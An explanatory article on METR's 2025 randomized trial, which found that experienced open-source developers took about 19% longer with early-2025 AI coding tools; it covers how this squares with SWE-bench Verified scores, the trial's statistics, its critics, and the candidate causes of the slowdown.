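# Randomized trials of AI coding tools and what they imply for benchmark gains

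## From a benchmark score to a faster programmer: the steps of the inference

AI coding tools use large language models to write and edit software. Researchers judge their usefulness in two main ways. In a benchmark, a model works alone through a fixed set of problems and a program marks its answers. In a randomized trial, people do programming work, and researchers randomly choose who may use the tool or on which tasks. There are far fewer trials than benchmarks because trials need willing programmers and months of their time, while benchmarks are easy to repeat with every new model.

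In early 2025, benchmarks and randomized trials gave results that were hard to reconcile. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 past issues (such as bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. The best AI systems of the time could complete 40 to 52% of these issues on their own, according to METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems and their risks. Between February and June, METR also ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own projects. They mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* had presented the newer model as the best yet on SWE-bench Verified. Yet *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was available.

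Whether this is a contradiction depends on what each number measures, and that takes some knowledge of how programmers work.

### How work moves through a project

An open-source project publishes its code in a repository, where anyone may read it and propose changes. Work usually starts from an issue, such as a bug report. In an example Becker and colleagues give from pandas, a popular Python package for handling data, someone reported that a correlation function returned values well above 1, the maximum for a correlation. A contributor wrote a fix that limits the result to between −1 and 1, and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. Another contributor reviewed it and asked whether other functions needed the same fix.

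The reviewer reads and tests the change to check that it works, performs well and follows the project's style, and may send it back. Once the comments are settled, a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, merges the pull request into the project and the issue closes. A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands. Review practices vary widely between projects, from checking every line to merging without any review.

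The time a developer spends on an issue includes reading, writing, testing and answering the reviewer. Developers can use AI for any of these steps. A coding assistant suggests or edits code while a person works, and a coding agent carries out a whole task by itself. SWE-bench Verified measures agents, whereas the developers in METR's trial could use either kind of tool, or none.

### How the benchmark marks an answer

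Each SWE-bench item comes from an issue that people have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and must edit the files. An automated grader then runs two sets of tests, and no person reads the agent's code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes both sets. The first contains tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and if they now pass, the grader counts the issue as solved. The second contains tests that passed both before and after the fix, which catch damage to unrelated parts of the program. All the tests must pass, and the agent never sees any of them. In one item, from a mathematics package called SymPy, a function crashed when a user gave it the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the function now returns the matching expression.

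"Verified" refers to a round of human screening. OpenAI hired 93 developers to examine 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each one, and threw out 68% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. The 500 items in the final set are mostly small jobs. The screeners judged that 196 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the items come from just twelve repositories, with nearly half from the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes.

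A score is the percentage of items solved by a whole system, not by a model alone. The system, called an agent, consists of a model and its scaffolding, the software that prompts the model, carries out its commands and feeds back the results. With a simple scaffold, Anthropic got 49% from an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against a previous best of 45%. Brand and Denain cite 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70.2% for the same model with a custom scaffold. The higher figure is well above METR's range for the same period. "Roughly half" therefore fairly describes what agents could do in a plain set-up, but understates what they could do in the best ones.

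The record score on SWE-bench Verified kept rising, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had found faulty tests among the unsolved problems, and signs that some of the problems and solutions had been in models' training data. Changes in how the benchmark is run also complicate comparisons over time. According to the research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, an upgrade to the group's scaffold and test environment that same month raised models' scores significantly.

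### What randomization buys, and what an interval tells

Comparing programmers who use AI with those who do not cannot reliably show whether AI helps, because the two groups differ in other ways that could affect their output. Keen users may be younger or more skilled, or may turn to AI only when a task looks suitable for it.

Randomization makes whether AI is allowed independent of an issue's difficulty and the developer's mood. In METR's trial, each developer listed real issues from a project and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then assigned each issue to one of two conditions, AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. Hard and easy issues should therefore be spread evenly across both conditions, apart from luck. The forecasts offer a partial check on luck. On average, developers expected the AI-allowed issues to take 116 minutes without AI and the others 106, a difference well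 within what chance produces. Becker and colleagues corrected for it in their main estimate.

This method has two limits. First, it compares allowing the tool with forbidding it, and developers who are allowed to use the tool may still choose not to. Second, random assignment makes the two conditions comparable with each other, but doesn't make the developers or their tasks typical of programming in general. If the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it, randomizing within the study can't remove the resulting bias, which is called a selection effect.

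Even a clean trial yields only an estimate, since a different random assignment would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, the method used to compute the interval would capture the true effect 95% of the time. METR's estimate of 19% more time has an interval from 2% to 39% more, so the data fit a trivial slowdown about as well as a severe one, and fit a speedup poorly. For ten of the same developers in a later trial, METR (2026) estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, a range that includes zero effect. These intervals account only for chance, however, and METR considers the later estimate unreliable because of selection effects.

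### Time and speed

"Faster" has two meanings in this literature, and they give different numbers for the same result. The plainest common measure is the time ratio:

time ratio = average time to finish a task with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden

A time ratio of 1 means that AI makes no difference, a ratio below 1 means a speedup, and a ratio above 1 means a slowdown. METR's result is a time ratio of 1.19, which means that its developers took 19% more time with AI. Because speed is the inverse of time, dividing 1 by the time ratio gives the speed with AI as a multiple of the speed without it. For METR's developers, this is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, so their speed was 16% lower with AI.

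The gap between the percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in speed widens as effects grow. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers with AI took 56% less time to complete a small programming exercise. They took 0.44 times as long as programmers without AI, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast, an increase of 127%. A reader who takes "56% faster" to mean 56% more work per hour would greatly underestimate the effect.

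| Result as reported | Time ratio | Change in time | Speed with AI, as a multiple of speed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% less time (Peng and colleagues) | 0.44 | −56% | 2.3 |
| 21% less time (Paradis and colleagues, also cited by Becker and colleagues) | 0.79 | −21% | 1.27 |
| 19% more time (Becker and colleagues) | 1.19 | +19% | 0.84 |

Other researchers count output over a period, such as lines of code or pull requests, and Becker and colleagues put the gains in those studies at 14 to 51%. If hours stayed the same and each unit of output represented as much work as before, these gains would correspond to 12 to 34% less time per unit. The second condition may not hold, because AI could lead people to write longer code or split their work into smaller pull requests.

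The signs of the reported effects also cause confusion. METR's later report uses "a speedup of -18%" to mean that tasks took 18% less time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, while their own figures are changes in time.

The ratio also compares average times, which can give a different result from averaging each task's ratio. Suppose AI stretches a one-hour task to two hours and cuts a ten-hour task to five. Total time falls from eleven hours to seven, a time ratio of 0.64. The average of the two tasks' ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which looks like a slowdown. For a developer who wants to finish work sooner, 0.64 is the relevant figure.

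### The five premises

The inference from a model passing a benchmark to programmers getting more done, and then to a faster industry, requires five assumptions.

1. *Code that passes the tests resolves the issue.* Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, while a maintainer also asks whether the change belongs in the project; METR later had maintainers judge AI code that had passed. Tests may also be too strict. OpenAI describes an item whose tests call for a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so that a sound fix without it fails.

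2. *Benchmark issues resemble a developer's own work.* The resemblance has several sides: the length of the task, the programming language, the age and size of the project, and how clearly anyone has written down what is wanted. Familiarity counts too, on both sides. A model has probably met Django's public code in training, and a developer may know a project's unwritten rules after years of work on it.

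3. *An agent's success saves the person time after prompting, waiting and review.* The benchmark score records no human time at all. Someone must describe the task, wait for the result or switch to other work, read what comes back, and notice if it is wrong.

4. *Time saved per task becomes more valuable output.* A person with spare hours may take on work that was not worth doing before. Value uplift is the change in the worth of a person's work due to AI, allowing for the different tasks they now choose, and it need not match the change in speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working at 3 times the speed thanks to AI, while the median answers on value lay between 1.4 and 2 times. These are people's own estimates, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size.

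5. *More output per person speeds up a whole firm or field.* Programming is one activity among many, and others may set the pace. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not amount to 8 times the research, since coding is only part of the job.

The third premise can be written as arithmetic. Suppose an issue would take a developer *T* minutes by hand, and trying an agent first takes *h* minutes of the developer's time. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the developer can tell success from failure, and a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping, the expected time is *h* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so the time ratio is *h*/*T* + 1 − *p*. The agent saves time only when *h*/*T* is less than *p*. If an agent succeeds half the time on an issue that would take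 an hour by hand, the time ratio is 0.75 when *h* is 15 minutes and 1.17 when *h* is 40 minutes. A benchmark estimates *p* for its own issues but gives no information about *h*.

A trial on developers' own tasks bypasses the first two premises and measures the time directly, including overhead and failures. This is its great strength, but it also means that a surprising result alone cannot show which step of the inference failed. The time ratio cannot settle the last two premises, whether it is above or below 1.

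People who assess the risks of AI care about every step of this inference because the work that speeds up may be AI research itself. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner and human oversight could fall behind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) set out this concern in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, but note that it is unclear how directly benchmark gains turn into productivity. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls tracking this possible acceleration a top priority and presents the developer trial as a method of early warning.

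## The 2025 METR trial: time to finish a task fixed in advance

METR wanted to time experienced programmers on work they would have done anyway. It recruited through professional contacts, programming forums and emails to active contributors to popular open-source repositories on GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a first questionnaire. METR kept about 20 who had a substantial record on their project and could take part, but several soon left for unrelated reasons. During the trial, METR stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused indefinitely and one for widespread cheating. It paid all three in full and excluded their tasks from the results, which cover 16 developers.

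The 16 developers knew their code very well. Becker and colleagues report that, on average, they had worked on their project for five years, or 59% of its lifetime, and had made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. Most had over a decade of experience as software engineers. METR paid them $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished issue would have rewarded speed, but Becker and colleagues thought it might also lead developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives developers no reason to hurry, but since the rate was the same with and without AI, it should have little effect on the comparison.

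The projects averaged 23,000 stars (a star is a GitHub user's mark of interest) and 1.1 million lines of code. A few outliers raise both averages. The transformers library from the AI company Hugging Face has 147,000 stars but accounted for only 2 of the trial's 246 issues, and a JavaScript library called stdlib has 8 million lines. Of the eleven projects that METR names, five have fewer than 6,000 stars, and only four have a million lines or more. Those four accounted for 78 issues, so under a third of the issues are known to come from projects of that size. The projects all had high standards for accepting code, and most had years of history.

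The 246 issues took two hours each on average. Developers picked them from their own plans, and METR asked them to split anything longer than about two hours where they could. About half the issues had never appeared on a project's own list, and the developers tracked these separately for the trial. All of the issues were real work that went through the project's usual channels. One developer completed 28 issues and another only 2.

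### One bug from start to finish

One of the stdlib issues concerned a function for splitting text into sentences, which split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three: "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!", "!" and "!". The developer wrote a description of the bug and forecast that fixing it would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After that, METR used a simulated coin flip to assign the issue to a condition, and it was assigned to AI-disallowed.

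The developer fixed the bug and submitted a pull request. Participants usually recorded their screens as they worked, and they reported two times for each issue. The first was the time spent before submitting the pull request, including understanding the problem, writing the code and testing it. The second was the time spent on any changes after review. Both counted only active work, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. For the sentence splitter, the times were 24 minutes and zero. A second time of zero means that the reviewer approved the change as submitted, or that nobody reviewed it.

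The fix, done without AI, took 40% of the forecast time. Nobody knows how long it would have taken with AI, because a developer who has fixed a bug once already knows the solution. The trial therefore compares averages over many issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

When a task was randomly assigned to allow AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and METR supplied subscriptions to the paid version, Cursor Pro, to those who needed them. Cursor completes code as the user types, answers questions in a chat window, and has an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. METR trained each developer in a half-hour call, until they could direct the agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

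In 44 screen recordings of AI-allowed issues, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 59%, counting its slower "thinking" mode, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. In about 16% they prompted no model, although AI autocomplete was running during most of the work. On AI-disallowed issues, METR banned all generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but let developers use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

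If developers don't use the tools on some AI-allowed issues, the two conditions become more alike, which shrinks the measured effect, whether it is a slowdown or a speedup.

### Why the task comes first

AI can inflate counts of pull requests or lines of code without more work getting done. Timing a task that the developer has already described avoids this problem.

The order of events also matters because developers who know they can use AI may choose different work, or describe it differently. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an essay written with help from two of the trial's authors, points out that this could have happened in an earlier field experiment, which found that developers with AI completed 26% more tasks. Those developers defined their tasks after learning whether they would have the tool. In METR's trial, developers chose their own tasks before randomization, which METR later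 described as the novel part of the design. Earlier experiments with a fixed task had mostly given everyone the same artificial exercise.

Because tasks were fixed in advance, the trial covers only work that developers could describe beforehand and in small pieces. Participants told METR that the issues were normal for their projects but shorter than average. The trial excluded reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which are both regular parts of a maintainer's job. Even for the work it covered, a description like "Fix the sentence splitter" doesn't specify how many new tests to write. One disputed explanation of the result is that AI led developers to do more than they needed to.

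### From 34% to 19%

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The proportional change in completion time is the time ratio minus one. The obvious estimate, dividing one observed average by the other, gives 34% more time.

However, random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed condition, where forecasts averaged 116 minutes, compared with 106 in the other condition. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of those forecasts gives 1.22, so this imbalance accounts for most of the gap between 34% and 19%.

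The main estimate makes the correction with a log-linear regression, a standard method for separating the influence of several factors on a quantity that varies by percentages:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · *AI* + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time an issue took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. *AI* is 1 for an AI-allowed issue and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. For the sentence splitter, *T* = 24, *F* = 60 and *AI* = 0. The regression finds the values of *α*, *β* and *δ* that best fit all 246 issues. In effect, it estimates how much longer an AI-allowed issue took than an AI-disallowed one with the same forecast. In Newman's summary, AI-allowed issues took 19% longer relative to the forecasts.

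The forecasts were often wrong, as the one for the sentence splitter was, but developers made them before the coin flip, so the errors should fall evenly on both conditions. The forecasts only need to carry some information about difficulty, and their correlation with actual times was about 0.6. Including them in the regression makes the estimate more precise because they account for some of the variation in task size that would otherwise be noise.

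The exponential of *β* is the time ratio, so *S* = exp(*β*) − 1. A 19% slowdown corresponds to a *β* of about 0.174. The published interval implies a standard error, a measure of how far an estimate may stray by chance, of about 0.08. The 95% interval for *β* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.019 to 0.329. Taking exponentials gives time ratios of 1.02 and 1.39, or 2% to 39% more time. Because of the exponential, this range extends slightly further above 19% than below it.

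Taking logarithms also makes the estimate less dependent on the few longest issues, which heavily influence an average in minutes. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling counts the same whether it turns ten minutes into twenty or five hours into ten. The exponential of *β* equals the ratio of ordinary averages only if the unexplained part, *ε*, varies in the same way with and without AI, a condition that Becker and colleagues state in their derivation. If AI made times more variable, with more issues taking very long, the ratio of ordinary averages would be higher than 1.19. This may be why the rough correction above reaches only 1.22.

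### Sixteen people

The regression uses 246 issues, but they are clustered because they come from only 16 developers. If one developer is unusually good with AI, that will affect all of that person's AI-allowed issues, so those issues are not independent evidence about how AI affects programmers.

The standard errors behind the published interval allow the unexplained variation to differ from issue to issue, but they don't account for clustering, meaning that several issues share a developer. Becker and colleagues defend this choice because METR randomized each issue separately and did not draw its developers at random from a larger population. On that reasoning, the interval applies to the work of these 16 people. They agree that clustering by developer is appropriate for claims about similar developers, and the intervals were similar when they allowed for it. Repeatedly resampling the developers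 and then their issues gave a somewhat wider interval. The lower end of the main interval is only 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero.

METR knew how close this was. Before publication, it considered leading with the developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time, for which the evidence is stronger. In an essay on communicating its results, METR (2025) explains that it decided against this because it would have understated a slowdown it had measured.

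Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, offers the trial's data as an exercise for statistics students and suggests a hierarchical model. Such a model gives each developer a typical working time and, optionally, a separate effect of AI, while still estimating an average across all developers. The separate effects may be useful because, as Willison (2025) noted, a quarter of the participants were faster with AI. However, those individual figures are based on about 15 issues per developer, split between the two conditions, so they are a poor guide to which developers AI helped.

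*Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025) raises a more radical objection, calling the error bars "made up". METR assigned issues at random, but developers then chose their order. A developer may get better with a new tool by the eighth issue, or be tired by the fourth in a row, so the time for one issue can depend partly on the others. The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that it does not. Recht also objects that the regression gives everyone the same percentage effect.

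The point about order is sound, and Becker and colleagues make it too. If developers saved the AI-disallowed issues for the hours when they had most energy, AI would look worse than it is. No participant reported doing this, but the researchers cannot rule it out. To test for early clumsiness with the tools, they left out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues from each developer, which made little difference to the slowdown. Recht's objection about a common effect is weaker, because random assignment still lets *β* estimate the average effect on the logarithmic scale even if AI helps some people and hinders others.

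Recht would accept only a simple summary of the average times in each condition and how widely they vary. He urged METR to release the data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has done so. By the raw averages he prefers, the slowdown is 34%.

A new trial with different people and projects might also give a different result. A 2026 reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials, as effects do in medicine and economics. Its estimate for METR's own trial is almost unchanged, at about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, but it puts the probability that AI slows developers on average, across all such trials, at only 66 to 79%. This is a good reason not to assume that the 19% slowdown applies elsewhere. The exact probabilities deserve less weight, because a single trial contains no information about how much effects vary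 between trials. That part of the calculation rests entirely on assumptions, including the choice of medical or economic studies as a guide.

### Checks on the times and the missing work

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways, including leaving out the forecasts, using the forecasts of time *with* AI, and comparing each developer's issues only with the same developer's other issues. All gave similar results. The table shows the checks that bear most directly on data quality and for which they give a figure.

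| Version of the analysis | Extra time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Raw ratio of average times | 34% |
| Without 25 early issues that METR randomized by another method | 20% |
| Length of screen recordings in place of reported times | 25% |
| Reported times for those same recorded issues | 24% |
| Extreme guesses for unfinished reviews | 14% and 23% |
| Only developers who finished every AI-disallowed issue | 42% |
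| Only developers who finished every assigned issue | 21% |

The developers themselves reported how long each issue took, and someone absorbed in working with an AI tool might lose track of time. On the issues that were recorded, the recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the reports, so faulty timekeeping is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

A smaller problem was that 27 issues had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so the time for changes after review was missing. Becker and colleagues filled each gap with the average for its condition, 15 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 9 for the others. They also tried extreme guesses, with an hour for every gap in one condition and zero for those in the other, and then the reverse. A slowdown remained both times. According to Reinhart's notes on the data, developers started to report this time only halfway through the trial, which would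 leave more than 27 gaps. Even so, the choice of guess should not matter much, since Newman reports that the times before review alone give similar results.

Missing issues could bias the estimate more. If developers abandoned hard issues when they had to work without AI, the remaining AI-disallowed issues would be easier, and AI would seem to cause a slowdown. Developers had promised to finish every issue once they knew the assignments. They left 13 unfinished, and the nearly even split between AI-disallowed (7) and AI-allowed (6) is reassuring. Excluding the three developers who left AI-disallowed issues unfinished increases the estimated slowdown to the 42% shown in the table, which is evidence against this explanation. The increase also shows how much the estimate can change when a few developers are excluded from a sample of 16.

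Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, and it is less certain that the ban on AI played no part in these. They dropped 11 because the work was too hard, 5 because it no longer mattered to them, and 3 because somebody else had done it. Difficulty is the reason one would expect if AI made the difference between finishing an issue and giving up. The developers said the ban had not influenced them, and METR reviewed the dropped issues and found no sign that it had, but this evidence depends on the developers' word and METR's judgement. The final split of 136 to 110 issues does not settle the matter, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

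The 16 developers rarely used AI when it was disallowed. Reviewers of the recordings found it in use on 3 of 54 AI-disallowed issues, about 6%, and at least one case looked like an accident. METR had the shorter recordings reviewed first, so less is known about long issues, where developers may have been more tempted to use AI. But using AI when it was disallowed makes the two conditions more alike, as does not using it when it was allowed. Newman argues that neither could turn a true speedup into a slowdown.

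Everyone knew which condition they were in, and no check can remove that problem. Drug trials hide the condition with a placebo, but there is no convincing placebo for a coding assistant. Developers might have worked harder without AI in order to beat it, a reaction known as the John Henry effect. Newman reasons that such enthusiasm should fade as the novelty wears off, and that the slowdown showed no sign of fading. This is fair evidence against a burst of extra effort at the start, but not against extra effort that stayed constant throughout the trial.

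Together, the checks make it hard to attribute the result to bad timekeeping, missing reviews or broken rules. They are much weaker evidence that another 16 developers would also have been slower.

### Claims the authors disown

Becker and colleagues expected people to read too much into their result. They list six claims for which, they say, it provides no evidence:

- *AI fails to speed up many or most software developers.* The authors do not claim that their participants or projects represent the majority of software work, or even its largest part.
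- *AI fails to speed up people in other fields.* The trial covered only software development.
- *AI will not speed up developers in this same setting in the near future.* Progress is hard to predict, and the five years before the trial had seen a great deal of it.
- *Nobody could have got a speedup from the tools of early 2025 in this setting.* Cursor had its models generate fairly little text for each request. Better prompts and scaffolding, or models given extra training on the project's own code, might have done better.
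- *Developers with much more experience of AI would see no speedup.* The participants seemed competent with the tools, but many more hours of practice could still make a difference.
- *AI did not speed up these developers on any of their tasks.* The estimates for individual developers suggest that it did help some of them.

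## Why the developers took longer: the candidate causes and the disputes over them

To see where the extra time went, METR paid people with programming and Cursor experience to label what developers were doing in 128 screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. These recordings covered 143 hours, or 29% of all the hours developers worked. METR then excluded recordings that showed banned use of AI, had long faults, or differed in length from the reported time by more than 20%. That left 84 hours in 74 recordings, 44 of which came from issues where AI was allowed.

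With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up what the AI produced (about 9%). They were also idle, with nothing happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of the time.

For a rough estimate, suppose the recorded issues had the trial's overall time ratio of 1.19, so that work taking 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. At these shares, waiting would account for about 5 of the 119 minutes, and reviewing and cleaning up for about 11. Those 16 minutes nearly equal the net loss of 19. The remaining 3 minutes arise because developers would have lost slightly more time on prompting, idling and other activities than they saved on coding and searching. The true figures may differ, because the labelled recordings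 under-represent long issues and small changes after review.

Idle time is hard to interpret because a developer whose screen is motionless may be thinking or may have left the room. One developer told the researchers they spent time on Twitter while the AI worked, while another never waited more than about 20 seconds. Another participant wrote after the trial that they tended to open a social network while a prompt ran and stay there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial. If others did the same, developers lost more time to waiting for AI than the 4% figure includes, because the time they stayed distracted after the AI finished would count as idle.

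### Twenty-one candidate factors

The recordings show what developers did, but not why they took longer with AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons, using surveys, interviews, the recordings and comparisons between subgroups. Some are ways AI wastes time, some are possible flaws in the experiment, and the rest are features of the setting that made the developers unusually fast or the AI unusually weak.

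| Verdict | Factors |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Over-optimism about AI; high familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten project knowledge |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; tasks that grew with AI; the order of the work; who agreed to take part; a preference for ease over speed; poor first versions of pull requests; below-average skill with AI; waiting for AI; failure to get the best out of the models |
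| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; banned use or under-use of AI; unfinished issues; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

"Likely" is a modest claim here. For the subgroup comparisons, Becker and colleagues added two terms to their main regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β*₁ · *AI* + *β*₂ · *X* + *β*₃ · (*AI* · *X*) + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

*X* is 1 for issues in a chosen subgroup, such as those of developers who had used Cursor before, and 0 for the rest. The time ratio is exp(*β*₁) outside the subgroup and exp(*β*₁ + *β*₃) inside it, so *β*₃ captures the difference. METR assigned *AI* at random but not *X*, so even a real difference doesn't prove that *X* caused it. Developers who had used Cursor may differ from the others in many other ways.

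The trial is also too small for such comparisons. In *Counting the Bandages*, a reanalysis of METR's public data, Lijo (2026) calculates that an overall effect must be about 25% or more for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues. By the same reasoning, if the issues were split into two equal subgroups, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if one subgroup's time ratio were about 1.6 times the other's. With so many comparisons, a few are also likely to show apparent differences by chance. Becker and colleagues call their analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single part of it.

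The data also don't show how often AI helped, because developers did each issue only once. AI might have saved a little time on most issues and wasted a lot on a few, or it might have slowed developers down on nearly all of them. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

### Experts in old projects

Familiarity is the likely cause with the best support from within the trial. For the later half of the issues, developers rated their experience with that type of task and how much of the issue they could complete from memory, both before the coin flip. The slowdown was greater on issues of a type they knew well and on those for which they needed little documentation. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It covers only half the issues, so the difference could still be due to chance.

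The developers' comments also suggest that AI helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as committing code) for the first time, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another said of being the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

Familiarity with the code can turn a speedup into a slowdown even if the AI performs equally well for everyone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that trying an agent takes the developer 15 minutes and succeeds half the time. The time ratio, *h*/*T* + 1 − *p*, is 0.75 for someone who would need an hour by hand, but 1.25 for an expert who would need 20 minutes.

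The evidence on the size and age of projects is thinner. The projects were about ten years old on average, and developers reported that AI did worse in large and complex code. One said that an AI tool introduced as many errors as it fixed when asked to restructure some code, and another said that the tool started editing unrelated parts of a file. Otherwise, Becker and colleagues rely on a contrast with earlier trials, in which AI sped up programmers working on small new programs. They do not compare the slowdown in large and small projects. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because each developer worked on a single project, so any effect of a project's size would be hard to separate from the skills and habits of the one or two people working on it.

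The evidence that developers took longer because the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project comes entirely from what developers said. One compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code a change belongs. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. People on the project knew about this case, but the model lacked that information.

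One participant later described losing time to such gaps. The developer asked an agent to write tests for a project that already had many examples in neighbouring folders. The agent left out the link to the bug report and invented new cases instead of reproducing the one the user had reported. The developer noted that these lapses would hardly matter in a new project, but here each one meant more checking and another prompt. With a carefully refined prompt, the agent would get three or four tests right in a row before going wrong again.

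Figures on reliability fit this account. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, according to usage data that exclude three developers with their own subscriptions. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% said they read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the solution by hand.

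If AI sometimes saves time and sometimes wastes an hour, it should make completion times more variable. Lijo finds that AI-allowed times varied more around the forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale, against 0.60 without AI. The difference is small and could be chance, but it affects the headline figure. When Lijo compares ordinary averages, with the same correction for forecasts, AI-allowed issues take 24% more time instead of 19%.

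These causes are hard to separate, even in principle. An old project accumulates unwritten rules, its maintainers know them by heart, and an AI tool working without them produces code that the maintainers must reject or repair. It would therefore make little sense to divide the 19% slowdown among the causes.

Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, so it is puzzling that they kept using it. One possible explanation is over-optimism, the remaining likely factor. Another is that some developers preferred an easier task to a quicker one, though Becker and colleagues list the effect of this factor as unclear. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. One participant wrote that getting an agent to do repetitive work was more fun than doing it by hand, though probably no faster. For such a developer,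 the slowdown is real but may be acceptable in exchange for more enjoyable work.

### Practice with the tools

Critics of the trial often attributed the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with the tools. Willison argued that AI tools have a steeper learning curve than people expect, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Even years of asking chatbots questions may not teach developers when to trust an agent in a codebase of a million lines.

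Becker and colleagues can reply that developers who had used Cursor before showed a similar slowdown to those who had not, and that the slowdown did not clearly shrink over a developer's first 50 hours with the tool. There is hardly any evidence beyond 50 hours. The original analysis had one developer with more experience than that, whose issues took roughly 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including this developer's issues brings the estimated effect of AI on completion time for the over-50-hour group to roughly zero.

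Long practice with AI could even produce a misleading speedup, because developers who come to depend on it may get slower without it. That would lower the ratio of time with AI to time without it, even if they worked no faster than they used to.

Becker and colleagues' warning about small numbers also applies to their own reply. With only 16 developers, the lack of a visible trend is weak evidence that nobody was learning. It makes a large improvement within the first few weeks unlikely, but it doesn't show what months of daily use would do.

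Quentin Anthony, a participant who publicly described doing much better than the rest, took 38% less time on tasks with AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Anthony attributed the other developers' slowdown to how they approached the tools, not to a lack of skill, saying that people keep prompting when they should stop because models often seem close to a solution. Anthony sets firm limits on time spent with a model and starts new chats often, because models become less reliable as a conversation grows. Anthony also picks models by task, using Gemini to understand code and Claude to restructure and debug it, and considers models good at writing tests but poor at low-level work, such as programming graphics chips.

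This may be good advice, but Anthony's result is weak evidence for it. If AI slowed everybody by exactly 19%, four or five of the 16 developers would still appear faster with AI, and the luckiest would appear to take about a third less time. This calculation assumes about 15 issues each and uses Lijo's figures for how widely times varied around the forecasts. In the trial, four appeared faster, and Anthony had the best result. The data therefore give little reason to think that these four had a better method than the others. METR's individual estimate for another participant had an interval from 40% less time to three times as long.

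Developers may also have used AI too much because they were in a study of AI. Several said the experiment had sometimes led them to use it unproductively. Those who described themselves as experimenting with AI, or as using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it as they normally would. Becker and colleagues do not consider the difference clear. If it is real, the slowdown in everyday work would be smaller than 19%.

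The new editor is a less likely cause. Some developers normally worked in a different program and switched to Cursor only when they could use AI, so unfamiliar shortcuts and menus might have slowed them on those issues. But among developers who used comparable editors in both conditions, the slowdown was 24%.

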